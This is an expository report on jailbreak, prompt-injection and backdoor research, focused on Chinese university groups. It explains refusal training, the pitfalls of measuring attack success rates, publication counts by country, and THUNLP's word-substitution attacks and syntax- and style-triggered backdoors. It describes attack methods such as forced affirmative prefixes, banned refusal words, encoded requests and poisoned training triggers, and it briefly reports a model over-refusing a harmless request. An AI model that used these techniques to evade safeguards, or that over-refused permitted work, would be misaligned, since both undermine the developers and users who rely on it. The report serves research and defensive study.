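# Jailbreak and Red-Teaming Research from Chinese Universities

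## What jailbreak research measures and which Chinese groups do it

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreak researchers look for such inputs, measure how often they work and try to explain why. This is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its failures. Universities in mainland China publish many jailbreak studies, on both American and Chinese chat models. Their results are mostly percentages called attack success rates, which are harder to interpret than they look.

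### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which teaches it languages, facts, programming and many unusual formats. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions. Commonly, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training applies the same procedure to harmful requests, for which the preferred answer is a refusal.

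Safety training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse certain requests, stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Companies often add a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, but the classic jailbreak targets the model's trained tendency to refuse.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a mild example. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused to say which tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign, but each answered when the same question was disguised.

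In a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a page with a cake recipe might include a line in white type telling any AI reader to finish with a limerick about flour. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the recipe and the summary ends in a limerick, the injection has worked. *SoK*, a review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), attributes the problem to models having no mechanism for separating trusted commands from untrusted ones.

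A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, someone might add reviews containing the word "marmalade", all labelled favourable, to the training data of a program that sorts film reviews. The program would then rate any review containing that word as favourable and sort the rest correctly. Ordinary testing will miss this unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

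### Why refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which later papers still use as a starting point. One, which they called competing objectives, is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. One of their attacks told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful acceptance. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions about wording, and once it has written the acceptance, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation. The attack got GPT-4 to answer 22% of 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming. When the researchers replaced the acceptance with a plain greeting, the share fell to 6%. Another attack forbade the usual vocabulary of refusal and worked on 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed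 its rules to encourage apologies, it worked on none.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model understands some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The researchers rewrote requests in a text encoding that large models pick up from the internet. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to attack this way. It answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding.

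Wei and colleagues argued from these results that making models bigger would not fix either fault. The standard training objective penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so safety trades off against plausible continuation even during safety training. Greater capability also enlarges the set of inputs that safety training has to cover. Training against known attacks helped only against attacks of the same kind. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study but remained vulnerable to other attacks. It also over-refused, rejecting a harmless control request under the role-play framing.

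The percentages describe models from 2023 and are now out of date. The explanations have lasted better, but they remain hypotheses, though well supported. Wei and colleagues could not see inside the commercial models they tested and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons for failure remain insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalization and conjectures that techniques a model resists individually may succeed in combination. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods by Zhou, Sun and Meng, adds weaknesses that arise while a model is generating its answer. A long or cluttered input can draw the model's attention away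 from the harmful part, and a model that writes one token at a time does not go back to reconsider an answer it has begun.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a compliant answer, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model. Early studies often used a rule that looked for stock refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a success, including nonsense and evasions. Most studies now use a language model as the judge.

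Judges make mistakes in both directions, and the mistakes do not cancel. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 40 of 200 requests, a rate of 20%. The judge misses 5% of the successes, so it finds 38 of them. It also counts 10% of the 160 failures as successes, which adds 16. The paper reports 54 successes, or 27%, and nearly a third of those never happened. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a study from Microsoft, give the general rule. If *a* is the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then on average

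reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

The judge's errors distort the score most when an attack rarely succeeds. With the same judge, an attack that actually succeeds on 4 of 200 requests would score almost 12%, about six times its real rate. Someone who knew *t* and *f* could recover the real rate by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. This is possible for few papers, because the error rates change with the target model and the attack.

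The assumed 10% is not pessimistic. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one, counted 5.8% of the failures in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. Judges that gave a single overall verdict were noticeably less accurate. Both sets are in English, and each comes from a paper that also proposed one of the judges, so the ranking is provisional. *JailMeter* (2026), the source of one of the sets, reports a far worse result for the judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark. That judge identified 98.63% of the real successes, but only 29.09% of the answers it counted as successes were real. On a set of 330 answers with 73 true successes, that works out to roughly 250 reported successes.

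*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, reports even worse results. Human labellers checked more than 6,400 answers that four open-weight models had given under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did little better than chance, and pooling their votes did not solve the problem. These results can be reconciled with Mu's figures because the samples differ. The labellers in Munich saw only answers that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample lacked the easy refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases, which also determine how high a reported success rate is.

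Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. The Munich study counted an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, even if the instructions would not have worked. JailMeter requires a complete answer. Wei and colleagues required the answer to be on topic but did not grade its quality. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested smaller models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

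### Repeated tries

Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attack works at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that the term "attack success rate" is used for both the average over tries (here 5%) and success in any try (here 64%).

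The calculation requires a separate *p* for each request. If an attack always works on one request in twenty and never on the others, its average success rate is also 5%, but it stays at 5% after twenty tries. Real attacks fall between these extremes, so converting between single-try and multiple-try success rates requires the results for each request.

Published comparisons have mixed single-try and many-try success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that credited its own method with 89% on a version of Llama 2 and an established rival with 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request, and the researchers kept the most promising answer, while the rival had one final output. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave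 a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though the judge was not identical.

Wei and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 for an "adaptive" attacker, who succeeds on a request if any of 28 attacks works. The best single attack reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. The 100% figure is the relevant one for judging whether a determined user can get through, but it isn't comparable to another paper's result for one attack.

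Judge errors also compound with repetition. If a model never complies and a judge wrongly flags 5% of refusals, the judge has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 answers, assuming the errors are independent. One flag is enough for the request to count as broken. The Munich study found a similar effect in practice. On one small model, a method that tries thousands of random variations had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

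### Access, transfer and comparison between papers

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output, so a program can use them to search for changes that make the model more likely to comply. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. Hong and colleagues add a gray-box category for attackers who get limited extra signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next words.

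White-box methods need access to a model's weights, but the attacks they produce can also work on closed models. A researcher can develop an input on an open-weight model and then try it on a commercial one. Success on the second model is called transfer. High white-box success does not guarantee transfer, so a study has to measure transfer separately.

For these reasons, attacks can't be safely ranked by the success rates in different papers. Hong and colleagues describe every result as a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. Two results are directly comparable only when all five match, including their settings. According to Zhou and colleagues, most benchmarks don't set a standard configuration that would make them match.

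Using the same judge everywhere does not solve the problem. In a worked example, Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems on which an attack truly succeeds half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%.

The test requests can also be flawed. The 160 requests in that earlier study of 17 jailbreaks included questions about using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's rules would forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests filed under forbidden political activity, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak.

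A low attack success rate can also mislead. Hong and colleagues tested 11 models against 20 attacks with matched requests and settings. In 20.3% of cases involving open-weight models, the model gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the version rewritten by the attack. For models behind commercial interfaces, the share was 4.2%. Sometimes the weaker model gave no harmful answer because it hadn't understood the rewritten request, but this was still counted as safety.

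One verified harmful answer proves that a weakness exists, whatever the reported success rate. A single study can also show that one attack works better than another if it tests both with the same requests, number of tries and judge, and the judge errs about equally on both.

### Chinese groups and the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking researchers tend to separate AI safety, which deals with harm that AI systems cause through accident or misuse, from AI security, which deals with protecting the systems from attack. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) notes that the Chinese name for the field, 人工智能安全, covers both, and translates it as "AI safety/security" where the context is ambiguous. Jailbreaks belong to both fields because they are attacks that make a system produce harmful output. Other *anquan* work may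 have little to do with jailbreaks or alignment. The projects of Chinese industry associations, for instance, dealt mainly with content and data security.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that follows AI safety in China, identified 11 key research groups in May 2024. To qualify, a group needed a researcher among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers about frontier model safety within about a year. Most of the groups were at universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai. The criterion counted all kinds of safety research, so a listed group may not specialize in attacks. The table shows the attack research and related safety testing that Concordia AI describes at mainland universities.

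| University | Unit | What it attacked or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | Statistical AI and Learning Group (TSAIL) | Image attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, with the company RealAI; jailbreaks of systems made of several models |
| Peking | Researchers working with the company lab WeChat AI | Backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools |
| Fudan | Natural language processing group (Fudan NLP) | Safety failures of models that use tools |
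| Shanghai Jiao Tong | AI Security Lab, in an international team | Risks from agents that do scientific work |
| Science and Technology of China | Researchers working with Microsoft Research Asia | Misuse of AI in chemistry, with a red-teaming benchmark |

Concordia AI's list includes two more Tsinghua groups. They are the natural language processing lab, THUNLP, which was attacking language models before ChatGPT appeared, and Huang Minlie's conversational AI group, CoAI. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested whether safety training holds when requests are written as computer code, is a state-backed institute outside the university system. The group at ByteDance, a company, is also outside that system.

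Groups at Beihang, Zhejiang, Huazhong, Wuhan, Nanjing and Renmin universities, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also publish on attacks. Their absence from the table is weak evidence about their importance, because Concordia AI's survey is more than two years old and left out safety research on smaller models.

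## How much of the research Chinese universities publish

Nobody appears to have published a count of jailbreak papers by country. Among the closest surveys of the literature is *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, in which Singh and Gupta (2026) analysed 410 peer-reviewed publications found with search terms such as "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". None of their six research questions concerned countries. Another, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sorts 2,328 safety papers from three large machine-learning conferences by topic, not by country. Any estimate of China's share has to come from counts of larger fields that overlap with jailbreak research, and those counts differ on whether China or the United States is ahead.

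### Safety and security research

Most of the available figures come from the Research Almanac, a free online database from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The observatory labels articles by topic, mostly with machine-learning models, and counts how many come from each country. The current edition covers 2019 to 2024.

American organisations contributed to 11,829 AI safety articles over the six years, or 21% of the world total, and Chinese organisations to 6,772, or 12%. Germany came third with 2,588. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%, so the totals understate China's recent position. If both countries had grown at a steady annual rate, China would have produced about 2,100 articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500, but this is a rough estimate because actual growth was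 uneven.

The observatory also counts highly cited articles, meaning the 10% with the most citations in each year. American organisations contributed to 30% of these and Chinese organisations to 16%. Most of that gap exists because American organisations publish more safety articles. About 13.9% of American safety articles were highly cited, compared with 13.5% of Chinese ones. The highly cited American articles averaged 235 citations and the Chinese ones 172. Tsinghua University had more highly cited articles than any other organisation, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon University's 126. Counting all safety articles, Carnegie Mellon was first with 646 and Tsinghua second with 588.

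These figures cover far more than jailbreaks. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks, as well as bias, explainability and the testing of deployed systems. A country with 12% of this field could have a very different share of jailbreak papers.

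The ranking reverses in adversarial machine learning, a narrower category that covers attacks on AI systems, such as misleading inputs and corrupted training data, and defences against them. It includes jailbreaks, along with much older work on fooling image classifiers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* page, Chinese organisations contributed to 8,984 articles, 27% of the total, and American organisations to 6,064, or 18%. Chinese output roughly doubled while American output fell by 9%. China also leads among highly cited articles, by 32% to 26%. Nine of the ten most productive organisations are Chinese, including Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Peking and Wuhan universities, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

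The observatory's definition of AI safety includes hostile inputs, so most articles on adversarial machine learning should also count as AI safety research. But China has 2,212 more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety, so at least a quarter of its adversarial machine learning articles must be missing from the safety count. One possible reason is a rule of thumb in the observatory's definition that makes articles less likely to qualify as safety research if they stress better benchmark scores, as many attack papers do. The 12% figure probably leaves out a good deal of Chinese research on attacks.

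Chinese organisations also publish the most cybersecurity research, by a smaller margin. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits them with 47,296 articles, compared with 42,997 for India and 35,994 for the United States. Seven of the ten most productive organisations are Chinese, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences first and Xidian University second. Most of this work has no direct connection with language models, but according to an earlier edition of the Observatory's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*, many of the ten most cited cybersecurity articles dealt with machine learning, including attacks on it.

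For articles that belong to both AI and cybersecurity, the observatory gives China 19% and the United States 17%, with the highly cited articles evenly divided. This category includes articles about using AI to detect malware and can also include articles about attacking AI systems. The table compares the observatory's figures for the four categories. Percentages in brackets are shares of all articles in the category.

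| Category, 2019–2024 | Chinese articles | American articles | Highly cited: China / US | Growth: China / US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) | 16% / 30% | 365% / 66% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 8,984 (27%) | 6,064 (18%) | 32% / 26% | 105% / −9% |
| Cybersecurity | 47,296 (18%) | 35,994 (14%) | 26% / 23% | 40% / 1% |
| AI and cybersecurity | 10,367 (19%) | 9,444 (17%) | 24% / 24% | 332% / 118% |

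Adversarial machine learning is the best of these indicators of jailbreak research because it is the only one limited to attacks and defences. It is still a weak indicator, since the articles go back to 2019, before there were chat models to jailbreak, and a country with many specialists in image attacks may not have as many in language models.

The national figures include companies and government institutes as well as universities. Companies seem to account for little of the Chinese total. Five of the ten companies that publish the most on adversarial machine learning are Chinese: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the State Grid Corporation. The observatory credits them with 385 articles combined, about 4% of the Chinese total, though the true figure is lower if any of them shared a paper. Smaller companies would add to that share, but universities and state institutes must have written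 most of the rest.

China produced 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States 394, a sharp reversal from 2024, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes fairness, privacy and environmental impact in responsible AI, as well as security and robustness. A change in the papers sampled could explain such a large one-year reversal as easily as a change in research could.

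### Research on language models

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, compared what language-model researchers in different countries work on. They used a small language model to identify papers about language models, based on titles and abstracts, among 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. This yielded 16,193 papers, with the annual count rising from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. The researchers then grouped the papers into 50 topics by the similarity of their abstracts and compared the ten largest topics in the United States, China and the United Kingdom.

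The United States ranked first and China second in every year. Reasoning, efficient model adaptation and the reduction of false statements were prominent topics in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Xia and colleagues found that China focused particularly on vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. The United States put more weight on applications and on prompting, the wording of instructions to a model. The largest topic in the United Kingdom was the use of language models to represent text as numbers. Xia and colleagues do not mention safety or jailbreaks when they discuss these national differences.

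This is some evidence that attacks don't dominate Chinese language-model research as a whole. It is little help in estimating China's share of jailbreak papers, because a country can produce much of the work on a small topic while devoting little of its research to it. Suppose Chinese researchers wrote 5,000 papers on language models, including 50 about jailbreaks, and the rest of the world wrote another 50 about jailbreaks. China would have half the world's jailbreak papers, but they would make up only 1% of its language-model papers. With 50 topics, the average topic holds 2% of the papers, so jailbreaks would be unlikely to reach the Chinese top ten.

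The sample is also selective because it consists of papers that leading conferences accepted. These may differ from the many jailbreak papers that appear only as preprints, which are posted online before peer review. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 English-language articles on language models for the same six years, about eight times as many as Xia and colleagues found.

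### Papers with authors in several countries

Every country's share depends on how international papers are counted. For example, a paper might have two authors in Wuhan, three in Singapore and one in the United States. Whole counting credits each country with one full paper, so this paper adds three to the combined national totals. Fractional counting divides one paper's credit among the countries. If each author carries equal weight, China receives one third, Singapore one half and the United States one sixth.

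| Method | China | Singapore | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |

Some counters instead give each country an equal part. China would still receive one third in this example, but so would the other two.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the almanac specifies whole counting, so the 6,772 Chinese safety articles are those with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. An article with both Chinese and American authors is included in both countries' figures, and adding the figures together counts it twice. The observatory assigns articles to countries by the institution named on the article, not by nationality, so a Chinese citizen working in California counts towards the United States.

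Whole and fractional counting can give very different results in a field with many joint papers. In a hypothetical set of ten jailbreak papers, four have only authors in China, four have equal numbers of authors in China and Singapore, and two have only authors in the United States. Whole counting credits China with eight of the ten papers, or 80%. Fractional counting credits it with six, or 60%. Under whole counting, the three national shares add up to 140%.

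Singh and Gupta found that only 20 of their 410 publications (4.9%) had authors from more than one country. At that rate, the choice of counting method would make little difference. However, the rate could be different for jailbreak research in general, because their sample excludes papers that exist only as preprints, and particular countries could collaborate much more closely than the world average.

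Under whole counting, a paper by one author at Tsinghua and another at Peking University counts once for China but once for each university. Papers by researchers who list two employers can also be counted twice. Adding up the paper counts in a university ranking therefore gives too high a total.

### Missing information and changes of method

Some articles in the almanac have no recorded country but still count towards the world total, which lowers every country's share. If a quarter of safety articles lacked a country, for example, China's 12% of all articles would be 16% of those with a known origin, and the American 21% would be 28%. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the underlying collection of articles gives no such figure for AI safety, but reports that 21% of articles across all subjects have no author data and that 28% of distinct organisations have no country.

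China has 57 safety articles for every 100 American ones. This ratio is more reliable than either country's share because missing data would not change it if the gaps affected both countries equally. Nobody has shown that they do, and Chinese institutions may be harder for software to identify because their names appear in several English translations.

The almanac also omits some work in Chinese, which lowers the Chinese figures. The observatory includes an article only if it has an English title or abstract. Some journals print English abstracts for articles in Chinese, but many of these articles are still missing because they appear in China-based journals whose data the observatory and many other foreign organisations can no longer obtain. The omission may matter less for jailbreaks than for other subjects, because researchers who want to reach an international audience publish in English,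 but there is no measurement to confirm this.

The observatory includes preprints and tries to merge each one with its published version by comparing titles, abstracts, references and authors. If the title and abstract change before publication, the software can miss the match and count the work twice. The observatory dates merged articles by their earliest version, so a preprint from December 2023 counts towards 2023 even if a conference published it the following summer. Counts limited to peer-reviewed work, such as the one by Singh and Gupta, avoid duplicates but leave out papers that never went through review. A country whose researchers post many preprints will look stronger in counts that include them.

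The labels are uncertain. To build the AI safety classifier, staff at the observatory read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each as relevant or not. When other researchers independently marked 256 of them, they agreed 75% of the time. In testing, about 73% of the articles that the classifier labelled as safety research were safety research, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles. These errors partly cancel in the total. Of every 1,000 articles with the label, about 731 qualify, and those are about 80% of all qualifying articles, so the true number is about 916. At these rates, the classifier would overstate the size of the field by roughly 9%.

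The classifier's mistakes would not distort national shares if they were equally common for every country, but they might not be. The classifier relied heavily on keywords and seems to date from the almanac's launch in May 2023, before most jailbreak papers existed. If it recognises newer attack terms poorly, it will undercount papers from the countries that publish most on attacks.

Comparing editions of the almanac is particularly risky. In the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* attributed 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or roughly 13,500, to the United States. The current edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year with far more research, yet the American count is lower, at 11,829. The American share of highly cited articles fell from 44% to 30%. China's share of all safety articles stayed at 12%, and Tsinghua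 rose from fifth to second among organisations.

At least part of the apparent one-year drop in American research comes from a change in method. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, explains that the observatory rebuilt its records of where authors work between the two editions. The new method added more than 3.5 million links between articles and countries and corrected others, which lowered some counts. The observatory also removed a commercial database that had supplied about 7% of the articles, but found that this affected regions and fields fairly evenly. The current figures are probably more accurate than the old ones, but comparing the two editions doesn't show a trend. Growth figures within one edition are more reliable because the same method applies to every year, although the observatory warns that the latest two years of data may be substantially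 incomplete.

Hong Kong also makes the two sources harder to compare, though this is a smaller problem. Xia and colleagues rank it separately, in fourth place by 2024, while the observatory's data may or may not list special administrative regions separately from the country they belong to. A reader interested in mainland universities therefore can't assume that "China" means the same thing in both sources.

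### Data that would settle the share

Calculating Chinese universities' share of jailbreak research requires a worldwide list of papers and the institution of every author. Concordia AI's database of Chinese safety papers can't supply the share alone because it has no world total. For leading conferences, a list of papers and a method for finding institutions exist separately. The public data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* include 286 papers on red-teaming, 298 on adversarial robustness and 199 on safeguards, accepted between 2019 and 2026. To find institutions, Xia and colleagues looked papers up in OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, had a language model read the first page when the index didn't list them, and searched by hand for the rest. Someone could apply that method to the public list to obtain national shares for all three topics.

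The result would cover only three machine-learning conferences, but jailbreak researchers also publish in language-processing and security venues. Singh and Gupta's sample has 24 papers from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and 10 from NeurIPS. None of the other machine-learning conferences in the three is among the sample's most frequent sources. OpenAlex would allow a wider search. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for a companion dataset describes labels for OpenAlex works that are likely to concern AI safety or cybersecurity. A researcher could search the labelled works, and a sample of the unlabelled ones, for papers on jailbreaks.

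Checking a random sample of 400 jailbreak papers by hand would be enough to estimate a country's share. The margin of error would be at most about five percentage points at 95% confidence, which is small enough to tell 12% from 27%. The sample wouldn't correct for papers missing from the list, so researchers with access to Chinese-language databases would have to estimate that gap separately. The count should also record where the lead authors work. Otherwise, a study that a Singapore laboratory designed and ran, with one co-author in Wuhan, would count as Chinese university research.

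## Early attack experiments at Tsinghua's natural language processing lab

Before there were chat models to jailbreak, researchers attacked text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Tsinghua University's natural language processing lab, THUNLP, published a series of these attacks between 2019 and 2021. Fanchao Qi, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun co-wrote all of the papers. Yangyi Chen of Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Mukai Li of Beihang University worked on the backdoor studies as interns at Tsinghua, and researchers from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab co-wrote two of the papers.

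A classifier has a fixed set of answers, so a program can check whether an attack changed the answer. The main weakness of the early results was that a program can't check whether the altered text still means the same thing.

### Word substitution as a search

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) treated creating such examples as a search problem in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. For example, an attacker might try to swap a few words in the favourable ten-word review "The hero bakes a pie in a charming final scene" so that a classifier labels it unfavourable while a reader still finds it favourable.

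The attack can change only words that carry meaning, which here are *hero*, *bakes*, *pie*, *charming*, *final* and *scene*. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original and share at least one sense with it. The researchers compared senses using HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two senses count as the same if they have the same sememes. The thesaurus WordNet lists no synonyms for "pie", but HowNet yields "cake", "pizza", "cheese" and dozens more. Replacing "pie" with "cheese" changes what happens in the film but not the reviewer's opinion of it, which is all the classifier is meant to identify.

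On short film reviews, this method found an average of 11 replacements per word, compared with about three from a thesaurus. The researchers threw out any result that changed more than a quarter of the words, so at most two words of the pie sentence can change. With 11 replacements for each of the six words, there are 1 + 6 × 11 + 15 × 11² = 1,882 versions, including the original, compared with 154 if each word has three replacements. A program can try all of them in either case, but a hundred-word review with 50 replaceable words, each with 11 replacements, has more than 300 billion versions with exactly five changes. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) later expressed the search as a problem known to be NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best solution quickly in every case.

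The search therefore looks for a good version rather than the best one. If *x*′ is an altered review, the program tries to maximise

*p*(wrong label | *x*′),

the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, within the limits on which words may change and how many. Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a technique inspired by flocking birds. The program starts with a group of copies of the review, each with one word changed at random. In each round, every copy tends to adopt words from the best version it has been so far and from the best version that any copy has found. Occasional random changes keep the group from settling too early. The search stops when the classifier gives the wrong label. The researchers called the attack black-box, but it needs the classifier's probabilities, so it would be gray-box in the later terminology of Hong and colleagues.

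One of the two targets was BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers then commonly adapted for classification. Zang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified examples from each of three datasets. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of the long film reviews in IMDB, changing under 4% of the words. It succeeded on 91.2% of the short reviews in SST-2 and 78.9% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The better of two earlier attacks reached 66.2% on SST-2.

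Human readers then labelled 200 of the altered SST-2 reviews. Of those that had fooled BERT, only 72% still had their original sentiment. If that sample is representative, the attack produced a valid adversarial example for about 66% of the reviews rather than 91%. This correction is slightly too large, because readers agreed with the official label on only 90% of the unaltered reviews.

The researchers also showed that an attack can succeed more often if it preserves meaning less well. Loosening the restrictions on one of the earlier attacks raised its success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 66.2% to 83.5%, but reduced the share of valid examples from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives a valid success rate of 49% before the change and 47% after it.

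Attacks were much less effective when transferred from one model to another than when aimed directly at a model. BERT still correctly classified about 65% of the SST-2 reviews that the program had altered to fool the other target, an older type of network called a BiLSTM. Adding 692 adversarial examples to the BiLSTM's training data helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate from 93.8% to just under 91%. Training with only valid examples, selected by hand, lowered it to about 89.5%.

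### Sentence structure and style as backdoor triggers

Early textual backdoors used a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger, which was conspicuous because it interrupted the surrounding text. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used sentence structure instead. With a paraphrasing program, they rewrote some of the training examples in a structure that was rare in the dataset, and gave them all the label the attacker wanted. One structure they tried was a question, so "The plot is thin" might become "Why is the plot so thin?" with the label "favourable". A model trained on enough such examples learns that the structure predicts the label, and the attacker can later activate the backdoor by rewriting any review with the same structure.

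Rare sentence structures worked best as triggers. Among six structures compared on SST-2, one found in 32% of ordinary training sentences gave a success rate of 88.9%, and one found in 0.01% gave 96.9%. The success rate is the share of texts containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label, counting only texts whose correct label is different. The backdoor also worked better in BERT than in the less capable BiLSTM. BERT could learn to recognise the rewritten sentences with 97% accuracy, compared with 78% for the BiLSTM. Qi and colleagues suggested that more powerful models might be more vulnerable because they learn more kinds of pattern. This resembles a later finding by Wei and colleagues that GPT-4 could read an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

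A companion study, *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used writing style as the trigger. A program rewrote reviews in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. The researchers chose the style that the target model could most easily distinguish from ordinary text, which on SST-2 was that of the Bible. Attacks in the biblical style succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for tweets, presumably because informal film reviews already read like tweets.

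Researchers measure a backdoored model's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test examples it classifies correctly, to check that it otherwise behaves normally. The structure trigger lowered BERT's clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less, and the style trigger lowered it by up to three.

| Trigger (target: BERT) | Dataset | Success rate | Success rate with ONION | Clean accuracy: with / without backdoor |
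|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | SST-2, film reviews | 100% | 40.3% | 90.9% / 92.2% |
| Structure | SST-2, film reviews | 98.2% | 98.0% | 90.9% / 92.2% |
| Structure | OLID, offensive language | 99.2% | 98.9% | 82.5% / 82.9% |
| Structure | AG's News, news topics | 99.9% | 97.7% | 94.1% / 94.5% |
| Style | SST-2, film reviews | 94.7% | 94.6% | 88.6% / 91.7% |
| Style | HateSpeech, hateful posts | 90.7% | 89.2% | 89.9% / 92.4% |
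| Style | AG's News, news topics | 97.6% | 97.3% | 90.8% / 91.2% |

People rarely noticed the rewritten sentences. The researchers mixed 40 poisoned reviews with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of poisoned reviews flagged with the share of flagged reviews that were poisoned. A perfect score is 100. The annotators scored 72.5 on inserted words, 86.8 on inserted sentences and 9.9 on changed structure. Someone who flagged a fifth of the reviews at random would score about 20. In a similar test in the style study, annotators scored 15.1.

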